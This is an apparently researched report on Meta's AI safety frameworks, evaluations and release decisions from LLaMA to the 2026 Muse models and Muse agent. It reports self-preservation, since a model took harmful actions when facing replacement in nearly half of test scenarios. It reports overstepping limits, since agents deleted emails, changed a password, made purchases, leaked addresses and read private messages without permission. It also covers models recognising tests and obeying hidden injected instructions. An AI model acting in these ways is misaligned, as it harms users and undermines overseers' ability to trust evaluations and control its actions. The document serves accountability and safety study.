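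The arrangement has advantages. Wang knows the model better than an outside committee would, and he can order retraining the same day. It is also now clear who is responsible for the decision, whereas the old rules didn't assign it to a specific position. Nobody outside Meta can say for certain who approved Llama 4.

He may also take the danger seriously. In a November 2026 essay, described in The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. He wanted the industry to leave its "default path", though he did not say whether Meta was on it. Even if he is sincere, he could still misjudge his own work, especially under pressure to succeed.

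Others at Meta can review the decision. A compliance function that Meta calls "internal governance" periodically reviews risk management, and the board of directors oversees compliance with the law and the company's product obligations. Neither has to approve a model before release. They might discover after a release that Wang had ignored the framework, and that finding could inform decisions about the next model.

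In April 2026 Meta was still developing a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework and serious dangers to the public, which could bring problems to light sooner. Employees would be able to report anonymously, with protection from retaliation. All reports would go to the governance function, the director and the chief AI officer, so Wang, as chief AI officer, would receive any complaint about himself. Anonymity would be of limited help in a lab of about 100 people, where the details of a complaint might identify its author.

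The framework gives the director of alignment and risk no protection from dismissal comparable to Protti's. The director's job includes telling Wang when his model isn't ready.

These internal arrangements matter more if there are few outside ones. Zuckerberg, who attended a White House lunch for the heads of AI companies on September 29, 2026, has argued that developers, rather than regulators, should set their pace, according to 전.

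### Muse Spark before its safeguards

Meta tested three forms of Muse Spark: the trained model by itself, a version without alignment training that Meta calls "helpful-only", and the Meta AI assistant, which combines the model with filters. The helpful-only version would refuse less, which made it better for measuring dangerous abilities. A low refusal rate in the trained model may not matter much if the assistant's filters catch the answer, but a high refusal rate in the assistant is little evidence of how a stolen model would behave without them.

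In chemistry and biology, the unprotected model was good enough to worry the testers. It did substantially better than human experts on some questions about biology and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta also tested it on what it calls bottlenecks, the practical steps in obtaining, making and using a weapon, and compared it with three open models whose names it withheld:

| Bottleneck test (score) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
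|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out Muse Spark helping a terrorist, so it gave the model a high rating. This was the cautious choice, particularly since open model A did about as well and anyone could already download it. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark didn't uniquely enable anything.

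The cybersecurity results were less alarming. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the exercises in Cybench, a public set of break-in challenges, on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved none of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. Meta rated it "moderate or lower" for both cybersecurity and loss of control.

### The safeguards and the closed release

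Meta added layers of protection to the assistant to reduce chemical and biological risk. The assistant refuses dangerous requests about a broad range of agents and weapons. Other systems detect repeated attempts and track a user's behaviour over a longer period, which could catch someone who asks about chemicals one day and ventilation the next. Meta doesn't describe these systems in full because that would help people get around them.

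Meta AI refused 98.0% of the questions in BioTIER, a set whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 75.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%. Meta AI also had the highest refusal rate on questions about chemical agents, at 99.4%.

But the comparison favours Meta. It tested its own model inside the finished assistant, with the filters on, while it tested its competitors' models through their developer APIs, which would have excluded any extra protection in those companies' own apps. Meta's figures are good evidence that its assistant refuses these questions, but they only weakly support the claim that it refuses them more often than ChatGPT does.

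The bar for acceptable risk is also fairly low. Meta's example standard requires a model to answer at least 80% of the BioTIER questions safely in normal use, and at least 40% when someone attacks it with known tricks. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack. Meta says it may require more of a stronger model.

With the safeguards in place, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and approved the model for use inside Meta AI. It did not release the weights or offer developers direct access.

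Muse Spark's low rating depends on Meta keeping the weights closed, though Meta may also have had commercial reasons for doing so. Meta assumed that attackers would not have the weights, so it didn't test what happens when somebody retrains the model to remove its refusals, as researchers had done cheaply with Llama 3. Filters and long-term monitoring also work only on Meta's servers. The assessment therefore couldn't have justified an open release, because the framework requires open models to be tested against people who can retrain them.

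Meta also put off part of the biological assessment, concentrating on known weapons and leaving a full study of new biological agents until a future release made one necessary. It reasoned that an assistant without developer access is less useful to a well-funded group attempting such research. That is plausible, though such a group could still use the assistant through a Meta AI account.

Before the final assessment, Meta gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of users, after a preliminary check and with the chemical and biological protections on. The framework permits this, and it can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but it also made those users part of the testing.

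### The weaker results

Outside the catastrophic risks, the results were mixed. In most of these tests, lower is better:

| What went wrong (%) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave banned content to a persistent attacker | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Helped with cyber misuse | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| Carried out harmful multi-step tasks | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
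| Obeyed hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Took harmful actions when facing replacement or a similar conflict | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

In the first row, another language model attacked Muse Spark, adapting its approach over several messages, and got content that broke Meta's policies in 44.6% of cases. The test left out the assistant's filters, and most banned content is far less dangerous than instructions for making a weapon. It is still a poor result for a company with so many young users. Against attackers who sent a single message, Muse Spark did about as well as GPT-5.4.

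In April, Meta's assistant could not yet act through other companies' tools, so most attacks on agents were a future danger, and Meta presents the agent tests as a baseline. The cyber figure is Muse Spark's best, but once Meta added its filters, the fast version of the assistant refused 30.3% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 11.0% for the model alone.

The last row is the most awkward because Muse Spark's score of 47.7% is close to a limit Meta had just set. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score on this test. Two of the three competitors scored zero. Meta doesn't say whether it chose the limit before or after it had the result. Either way, a model that acts harmfully in almost half of the test scenarios can pass, so the limit is too generous to distinguish a well-behaved model from a bad one.

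Human testers from outside Meta also found a handful of ways around the model's refusals. Meta fixed "the majority" in the assistant before launch, so the assistant apparently launched with some still working.

Meta gives no figures for ordinary harms, such as advice on self-harm or abuse. It says it set internal limits, partly by looking at competing products, and made sure the assistant met them. The company published more than this for Llama 2. These are the harms that a teenager using Instagram is most likely to encounter.

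Readers also had to wait for the weak results. Meta launched the model on April 8 and announced the safety report in a post that day, writing that its tests showed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". The report is dated April 28. The framework only requires a report "in a timely manner", and 20 days may count as timely. But for those 20 days, people had a more favorable account of the model than the one Meta's testers eventually signed.

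### A model that notices tests

Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. This is directly relevant to the new rules because one of the dangers in the framework is that a model's behaviour in tests stops predicting its behaviour in use.

In Meta's follow-up, awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. The model mentioned that it might be under test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones, and the figure was close to zero on the internal tests of dangerous abilities. Meta suggests that public material about the outside tests may have contributed. This is fairly likely, since a model trained on the internet may have read about them.

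This is fairly reassuring about the high rating in biology, because the model doesn't seem to have hidden its abilities. It is less reassuring about the model's good behavior, since Muse Spark's high honesty scores came from public benchmarks, the tests it was most likely to recognize.

The method also detects only suspicions that the model writes down. In a footnote, Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could make an entire evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out. Meta gave a moderate rating mainly because Muse Spark wasn't sophisticated enough to do this. When testers gave it a hidden goal alongside its main task, it performed noticeably worse.

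### What Meta disclosed in April and in July

In the launch post for Muse Spark, Meta wrote that "we" did not consider the Apollo finding a reason to hold back the model. The safety report clarifies who "we" were by identifying the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as the key decision-makers on the model's risk levels. They consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams throughout, and the review ended with agreement on where to deploy the model and "sign-off" on the ratings.

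Meta doesn't mention any disagreement or say what the other teams asked for. It also doesn't say who approved the launch, as opposed to the ratings, but under the framework that decision was Wang's.

The next version came three months later. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, covers a model that was better at hacking and available to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. The model solved 92.9% of the Cybench exercises on the first attempt. Meta again gave the unprotected model a high rating in chemistry and biology, and this time could not rule out a high rating in cybersecurity. After accounting for safeguards, Meta lowered every rating to "moderate or lower".

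Many of the earlier weaknesses had shrunk. The new model took harmful actions in 1.1% of the conflict scenarios, down from 47.7%. It obeyed hidden instructions in 0.7% of the AgentDojo attacks and failed the persistent attacker test 0.5% of the time. The July report gives the first Muse Spark 25.2% on that last test, not 44.6%, so figures from the two reports aren't comparable. Meta evidently could fix much of this within three months. It is debatable whether Meta should have waited in April, because the assistant couldn't yet do most of what the agent tests measured.

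The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. On a test of how well a model understands its own circumstances, the score rose from 29.3 to 55.1. A model that knows more about its situation is better able to notice that it is being tested, so its near-perfect behaviour in staged conflicts is weaker evidence than it would be from a less aware model.

As it did with Llama, Meta also recommends that developers with access to the model add their own safeguards, limit the tools the model can use and isolate it from other systems. But Meta hosts this model itself, which gives it more control than it had over Llama.

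The governance section was shorter in July than in April, although Meta rated the second release as riskier. In April, Meta named the two posts responsible for the decision and the departments they consulted. In July, it wrote only that it had followed the framework, "including oversight and decision-making processes". It cited the same version of the rules, so the decision presumably rested with the same two posts.

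## Release decisions: when safety work held a model back and when it did not

Meta has twice acknowledged holding back a release for safety reasons. In July 2023 it postponed a mid-sized version of Llama 2, which it never released as a chatbot. In 2026 it kept its personal agent, Muse, from users for several months, then released it while employees were still reporting serious faults.

### LLaMA, February 2023

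FAIR gave the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, on terms that ruled out commercial use. The model had none of the safety tuning that Llama 2 received, so choosing who got the weights was the main protection against misuse. Meta did not limit the later Llama models to researchers.

That protection lasted about a week. Someone with access leaked the weights, and a download link spread from the message board 4chan. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but by then anyone who wanted the file could find it.

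It is unclear whether safety staff had asked for the restriction on LLaMA. FAIR had also limited access to its earlier model OPT-175B, so the lab may have been following habit rather than responding to anything its testers found. FAIR still owned LLaMA, and its researchers usually released their work freely, so someone must have thought a language model needed more care than other software.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, a commentary from late 2024, cites their letter in arguing that Meta cannot stop anyone from misusing a model once its weights are public. A company that hosts its own model can ban users who abuse it and fix weaknesses after they are found.

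In July, Meta let anyone who accepted its licence download Llama 2, its next release after the leak. Whatever Meta told the senators, it acted as if the leak had shown that guarding its weights was pointless, not that it needed to guard them better.

### The Llama 2 model that never came

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes and released chat versions of three. In a footnote to the paper, Touvron and colleagues wrote that they were delaying the 34-billion-parameter model because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team" it.

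This is the clearest case of safety work delaying a Llama model, and the evidence is good because Meta published the reason itself, without being asked. Meta decided to wait because the testers had not finished their work, even though they had not found the model dangerous. A company that takes its tests seriously has to be willing to delay a release for this reason, since otherwise a model could skip a test simply because time ran out.

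But the delay did Meta little harm. The more capable 70-billion-parameter model came out on schedule, as did two smaller ones, and developers who had hoped for the middle size could use the one above or below it. Meta's red team got the delay it wanted without having to hold up the launch of Llama 2. The paper does not indicate what would have happened if the 70B model had been the one short of testing.

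Meta never released the postponed 34B version of Llama 2-Chat, and it didn't explain why. In August 2023 it released a 34B version of Code Llama, its family of coding models built on Llama 2. So the missing tests prevented the release of one chatbot, but people could still get a Meta model of that size. The red team may never have got round to testing the chat version, or Meta may have seen little point in finishing it once work on Llama 3 was under way.

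The footnote also doesn't say who made the decision. The whole project belonged to GenAI, so the people in charge of the launch most likely agreed to the delay themselves.

### Llama 3.1 405B

The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, was the point of the July 23, 2024 release, and Meta had no smaller model to offer in its place. Zuckerberg wanted the weights to be public. He has argued that advanced AI should not be concentrated among a few companies, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes.

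Meta had more safety evidence before this decision than before any earlier one. It had run an exercise on planning a chemical or biological attack, and a hacking exercise with 62 employees. People did not do significantly better with the model than without it in either exercise. These results could have served as a reason to release the model.

Transformer quotes Meta's finding that Llama 3 could "automate moderately persuasive multi-turn spear-phishing attacks", meaning it could hold a conversation designed to trick a particular person into giving something away. The model also complied with plainly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time. Meta's researchers expected developers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments", which Transformer calls wishful thinking.

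Criminals can leave those guardrails off, and the commentary lists several reported misuses of Llama:

- Researchers at Indiana University found hacking tools for sale on the dark web, many of which ran on versions of Llama 2 without its refusals.
- The security company CrowdStrike suspected that an intruder had used Llama 2 against a North American financial services firm in 2023.
- A ransomware hacker told another security company that he used Llama to sort through stolen data.
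- Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models to develop AI tools. Molly Montgomery, a public policy director at Meta, replied that any such use was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

Montgomery was right about the policy, but Meta had little ability to enforce it. The company learned of the military use from journalists and had no user account it could close.

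These cases don't settle whether Meta was wrong to publish the 405B model. Most of them involve Llama 2, the CrowdStrike case is only suspected, and a hacker who sorts stolen files with Llama could have used another open model. The commentary also acknowledges that people can trick ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into helping with crimes. The release was defensible given what Meta knew in July 2024. The lack of a published standard that the model could have failed is harder to defend. Meta's first rules for catastrophic risk came seven months later, so the testers could report what they found but not whether the model had exceeded a set limit.

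The tests led Meta to adjust its filter, Llama Guard 3, but no published account suggests that they changed the release date or that anyone proposed keeping the weights closed.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

When Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, April 5, 2025, its Frontier AI Framework had been in place for two months, and a "high" rating under it would have ruled out a release. Meta didn't give the model's rating in the launch post. It also didn't follow the post with a technical paper like those for Llama 2 and Llama 3, which had been outsiders' main source of information on the company's red teaming. Meta released the filters designed for the new model 24 days after the model itself.

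The public focused on performance instead. Meta had claimed that Maverick, the middle-sized model, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a wide range of tests. Users were unimpressed, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Maverick did poorly on nearly every independent benchmark, according to Williams.

Two accusations followed, and people often confuse them. *Life After Llama* recalls that critics claimed Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark questions. A Meta executive denied this, and nobody has proved it. The other complaint, which is well founded, was that Meta had tuned particular versions of the model for prominent benchmarks, reported their scores and then released different versions. Meta's launch post attributes its score on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The disclosure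 was accurate but easy to miss, and LeCun later admitted that Meta had fudged the results, so it is hard to treat the matter as a misunderstanding.

Mowshowitz concluded that Meta belonged among the labs "whose pronouncements about model capabilities are not to be trusted". The same doubt applies to safety, because if Meta's staff measured a model's quality on one version and shipped another, readers can't assume that the red team tested the released version. A technical paper would normally specify which version was tested. There is no evidence that Meta tested the wrong version for safety, but it had made its assurances harder to accept.

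Outsiders can't easily tell who approved Llama 4's release, because the old framework didn't assign that decision to a particular position. They also lack the model's rating and detailed test results.

Meta did hold back Behemoth, the giant Llama 4 model that helped train the other two, after previewing it in the launch post. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth because engineers were struggling to make it enough of an improvement on earlier models. Wang's new team later abandoned it. An unreported safety problem could have contributed, but the reported explanation fits the rest of that spring, when Meta had just been embarrassed by models that fell short of their advertised scores.

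A year later, Meta again postponed a model, code-named Avocado, because of weak test results. It released its first new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as a closed model, and judged the remaining risk acceptable within its own assistant. By then Meta had delayed two important models because they weren't good enough. A poor coding score could evidently delay a launch, but no published safety score had delayed a flagship Llama.

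### Muse Glimmer and the promise of open weights

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weights model since Llama 4. It is a small model, trained on the outputs of Muse Spark and compressed to run on a good home computer. Meta published more about the model's dangers than it had about Llama 4's.

In the model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, Meta explains that Glimmer is too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The rules therefore didn't require an assessment, but the Preparedness Team carried one out "as a matter of prudence". It compared Glimmer with two open models of similar size, from Google and Alibaba, and with the much larger Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

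| Test (% correct) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Glimmer did about as well as models of its size and worse than Kimi K3 on every test, though it came within two points of Kimi K3 on laboratory protocols. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to "materially enable new threats" and rated the chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower". Separate tests on the practical obstacles that stop would-be attackers led to the same rating.

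That conclusion is sensible for one more small model when several already exist, but it relies on a comparison with models that anyone can already download. Meta had dropped that standard for frontier models in April and instead asked what people could do without any general-purpose AI. Glimmer wasn't a frontier model, so the stricter standard didn't apply and Meta broke no rule.

Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for the other two catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, instead of measuring them. It rated both "moderate or lower" because Muse Spark had received those ratings and Glimmer was generally weaker. A weaker model is probably worse at hacking, but Meta had assessed Muse Spark as a closed model running on Meta's own servers, where it could watch for abuse. Glimmer runs on other people's computers, where no one is watching for abuse. In the card, Meta doesn't report any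 tests of what Glimmer does after someone retrains it to stop refusing.

The everyday results were mixed. Hidden instructions in the material Glimmer read took it off course in 28.4% of attacks, against 25.6% for Google's model and 40.3% for Alibaba's. In a privacy test, Glimmer shared remembered personal details with the wrong people in 26.4% of cases, more than twice as often as Google's model. Meta had designed Glimmer for agents that act on a user's behalf, so these are the faults its users are most likely to meet. In the card, Meta recommends that developers have a person confirm any irreversible action.

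Neither result delayed the release, and Meta doesn't say that either was meant to. According to The Indian Express's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model against its own safety standards for open-weight releases. Meta has not published what score would have counted as a failure.

On the same day, Zuckerberg promised on X that Meta would "soon" release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much stronger model. Meta released them on October 15 as Muse Spark Open, with the extra safety training that Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) also reports.

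A little over nine weeks passed between the promise and the release. Some of that time presumably went on safety training, so safety work may have determined when the model came out. But Zuckerberg had not named a release date, so the release missed no deadline. He had also made the promise in public, so a tester who concluded in September that a determined user could defeat the training would have had to persuade the chief executive to go back on it.

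Three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta released its strongest model, Muse Wonder, to developers. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that it had trained the models to protect private information and refuse harmful requests, and that a full report with more safety evaluations "will be available soon". In April, Meta had also published the Muse Spark report after releasing the model. Meta may well have completed the evaluations before the launch, but outsiders could not compare them with the release decision until afterward.

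### The Muse agent: the delay

The decision to release the Muse agent, a product, was more about how it might harm its own users than whether its model could help build a weapon. This is the only case in which named people who worked on a Meta AI release have described a long delay for safety.

A New York Times account, carried by The Indian Express, traces the project to OpenClaw, an agent that an Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, released in November 2025. OpenClaw could operate a computer by itself, and Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI products, liked it so much that he ordered 200 small Apple computers for employees to run it on. Meta set out to build a version for people who weren't software engineers. Friedman showed this version to the board in February 2026, when it still ran on Anthropic's models.

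That month, Summer Yue, a member of Meta's safety staff and the contact for its Muse Spark safety report, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it began deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

In April, Muse Spark gave Meta its own model for the agent. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told the Times that the company had a version it could have released then, but Meta didn't release it. In tests, the agent had sometimes disobeyed employees or led them to buy things from fraudulent websites. Shah also told Reuters that Meta had delayed the product in April to make it more secure, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026).

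Meta spent the extra months on the system around the model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that other people's agents can't reach. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. A second program, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and checks what Muse is about to do on the internet.

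Suppose someone asks Muse to buy a used bicycle on Facebook Marketplace, and the seller wants to know where to deliver it. Muse drafts a reply with the user's home address. The Sentinel can let the message through, block it or ask the user. If it asks about everything, users will soon approve requests without reading them. Meta's executives acknowledged this danger to Axios (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). So Meta designed the agent to ask about sensitive actions and to go ahead with minor ones that the user has already authorized, although it is difficult to decide which actions are minor.

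Meta deserves credit up to this point. Safety staff, or at least people worried about safety, found faults in a product that the company badly wanted. Meta held it back through the spring and most of the summer and rebuilt parts of it.

### The Muse agent: the release

The Times gives a less flattering account of how the delay ended. In August, a 14-person startup called Instinct was winning users with a similar agent. Three people who knew about the discussion said Zuckerberg called in Wang and Friedman and declared the agent ready despite its risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of safety concerns from recent tests, including a case where Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched the agent on September 8.

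A Meta spokesperson disputed that pressure from Instinct was the reason Zuckerberg had pushed for the release, and said the company had "even delayed shipping Muse for several months to make sure we got this right". In the published part of the statement, he didn't deny that the meeting took place, that Zuckerberg declared the product ready or that the testers had reported the password change.

A week after the launch, Zuckerberg wrote on X that each lab is responsible for going no faster than it can safely train its models, and has good reason to hold to that. Other executives had just called for the industry to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he offered Muse's postponement as an example of Meta slowing down on its own, and argued that the prospect of legal and financial consequences would make companies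 careful.

Shah, Zuckerberg and the anonymous sources agree that Meta waited for months because of safety, but they disagree about why it stopped waiting. Shah told Reuters that the extra work had allowed the product to "hit the minimum bar" for release. If so, Meta would have launched in September even if Instinct hadn't existed. That's possible, but three people told the Times otherwise, and Meta hasn't published its minimum bar, so it could easily lower it when a competitor appears.

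The reports from that week don't suggest that the product had clearly passed. One employee told colleagues that an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party had bypassed its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Another had set Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly and found that it stopped checking after about 15 minutes. A third was more positive, calling it the "third participant" on a honeymoon in Indonesia. Meta did not respond to Reuters' questions about these posts.

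### The Muse agent: faults after launch

More faults emerged after launch. Muse gave a user's address to a Marketplace seller without permission, the kind of message the Sentinel was meant to catch. It also read someone's private text messages and later brought up what it had read. The Times called these "a few safety hiccups" and judged the decision to release successful so far, with 1.8 million people using the agent every day.

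Reuters later gave a more negative account, based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees, in an article that The Straits Times published as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. In one case, the agent booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. In another, it reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had never connected to the agent.

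Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to reproduce that last fault. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through the phone's notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used accessibility tools and screenshots. The same requests failed on an iPhone. In the two successful cases, Muse bypassed the tool that lets users choose which apps it may connect to and relied on general permissions they had granted during setup.

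This is the best evidence of a fault in the released product, because outsiders could reproduce it. It also suggests a weakness in Meta's thinking about safety during the delay. The company had built an elaborate system to control what Muse does, but a user's consent to notifications, given once on the first day, let the agent read things the user never meant to share. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, answered that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That describes the settings accurately but doesn't address what people thought they were agreeing to. Apple tightened its rules the week the article appeared, effectively blocking this kind of access on its laptops.

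In the most alarming reports, which are harder to judge, several employees received messages that seemed to belong to other people. One, who used Muse to check tides and weather for fishing, got the balances of two bank accounts he had never mentioned to it. If the balances were real, Meta had failed to keep users' data separate. Roberts said that many such messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right. In late September, a member of the team had at first attributed a similar report to a temporary glitch that was fixed the same day.

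Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". Two dozen complaints from staff are few for an app with more than 10 million downloads, but the true number of incidents is probably much larger, because Meta's employees are a tiny part of the app's users and know where to report a fault. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does.

The August meeting also raises a question about reporting lines. According to the Times, Zuckerberg met with the head of models and the head of products. The account doesn't mention a director of alignment and risk or anyone from Michel Protti's risk review, which is supposed to check new products before launch, though they may have given their views elsewhere. If the account is right, the people who knew of the faults were talking to Zuckerberg, who wanted the release, and each of the two executives he met had a model or product of his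 own at stake.

### What has delayed a release at Meta

| Release | What happened | Reason on record | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Researchers only, then leaked | None tied to a safety finding | Not known | Good on the terms, poor on the motive |
| Llama 2 34B chat, July 2023 | Delayed, never released | Too little red teaming | Not known | Meta's own paper |
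| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Weights released | No known delay | Not known | Meta's papers |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Weights released | No known delay | Not known | Launch post, no paper |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | Delayed, then abandoned | Performance | Wang's team abandoned it | Press reports |
| Avocado, March 2026 | Delayed | Performance | Not known | Press report from unnamed sources |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Weights released | No known delay | Not known | Meta's model card |
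| Muse agent, September 2026 | Delayed about five months | Safety | Zuckerberg ended the delay | Named executives on the delay, unnamed sources on its end |

Meta held back its most important models, Behemoth and Avocado, reportedly because they weren't good enough. Behemoth, the largest Llama, never became good enough. Avocado was the first real test of a laboratory that had cost billions of dollars.

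Safety work has also delayed releases, and Muse's five-month delay was longer than Avocado's postponement. But both safety delays came when waiting would do Meta little harm. In 2023 Meta had three other sizes of Llama 2 to offer. In April 2026 it had no large competitor in personal agents for consumers, and a disastrous launch would have hurt it more than a late one. Once Instinct began to attract users, waiting became more harmful to Meta, and according to the Times, Zuckerberg then decided that the remaining faults were tolerable.

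Safety findings have been able to delay a release. In the only case where the record shows who ended the delay, the chief executive did, and there is no sign that the people who had found the faults had to agree. This conclusion rests on three anonymous sources, whom Meta partly contradicts. It would be weaker if Meta published the minimum bar that Shah mentioned and showed that Muse had met it in August.

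The record probably misses some cases. Few reporters would cover a two-week pause to fix a model's answers about self-harm, and Meta might never mention it. Larger safety delays are less likely to have stayed secret, because Meta has good reason to publicize them. A week after Muse launched, Zuckerberg presented its delay as an example to the industry. Testers had still been finding faults in the agent in August.
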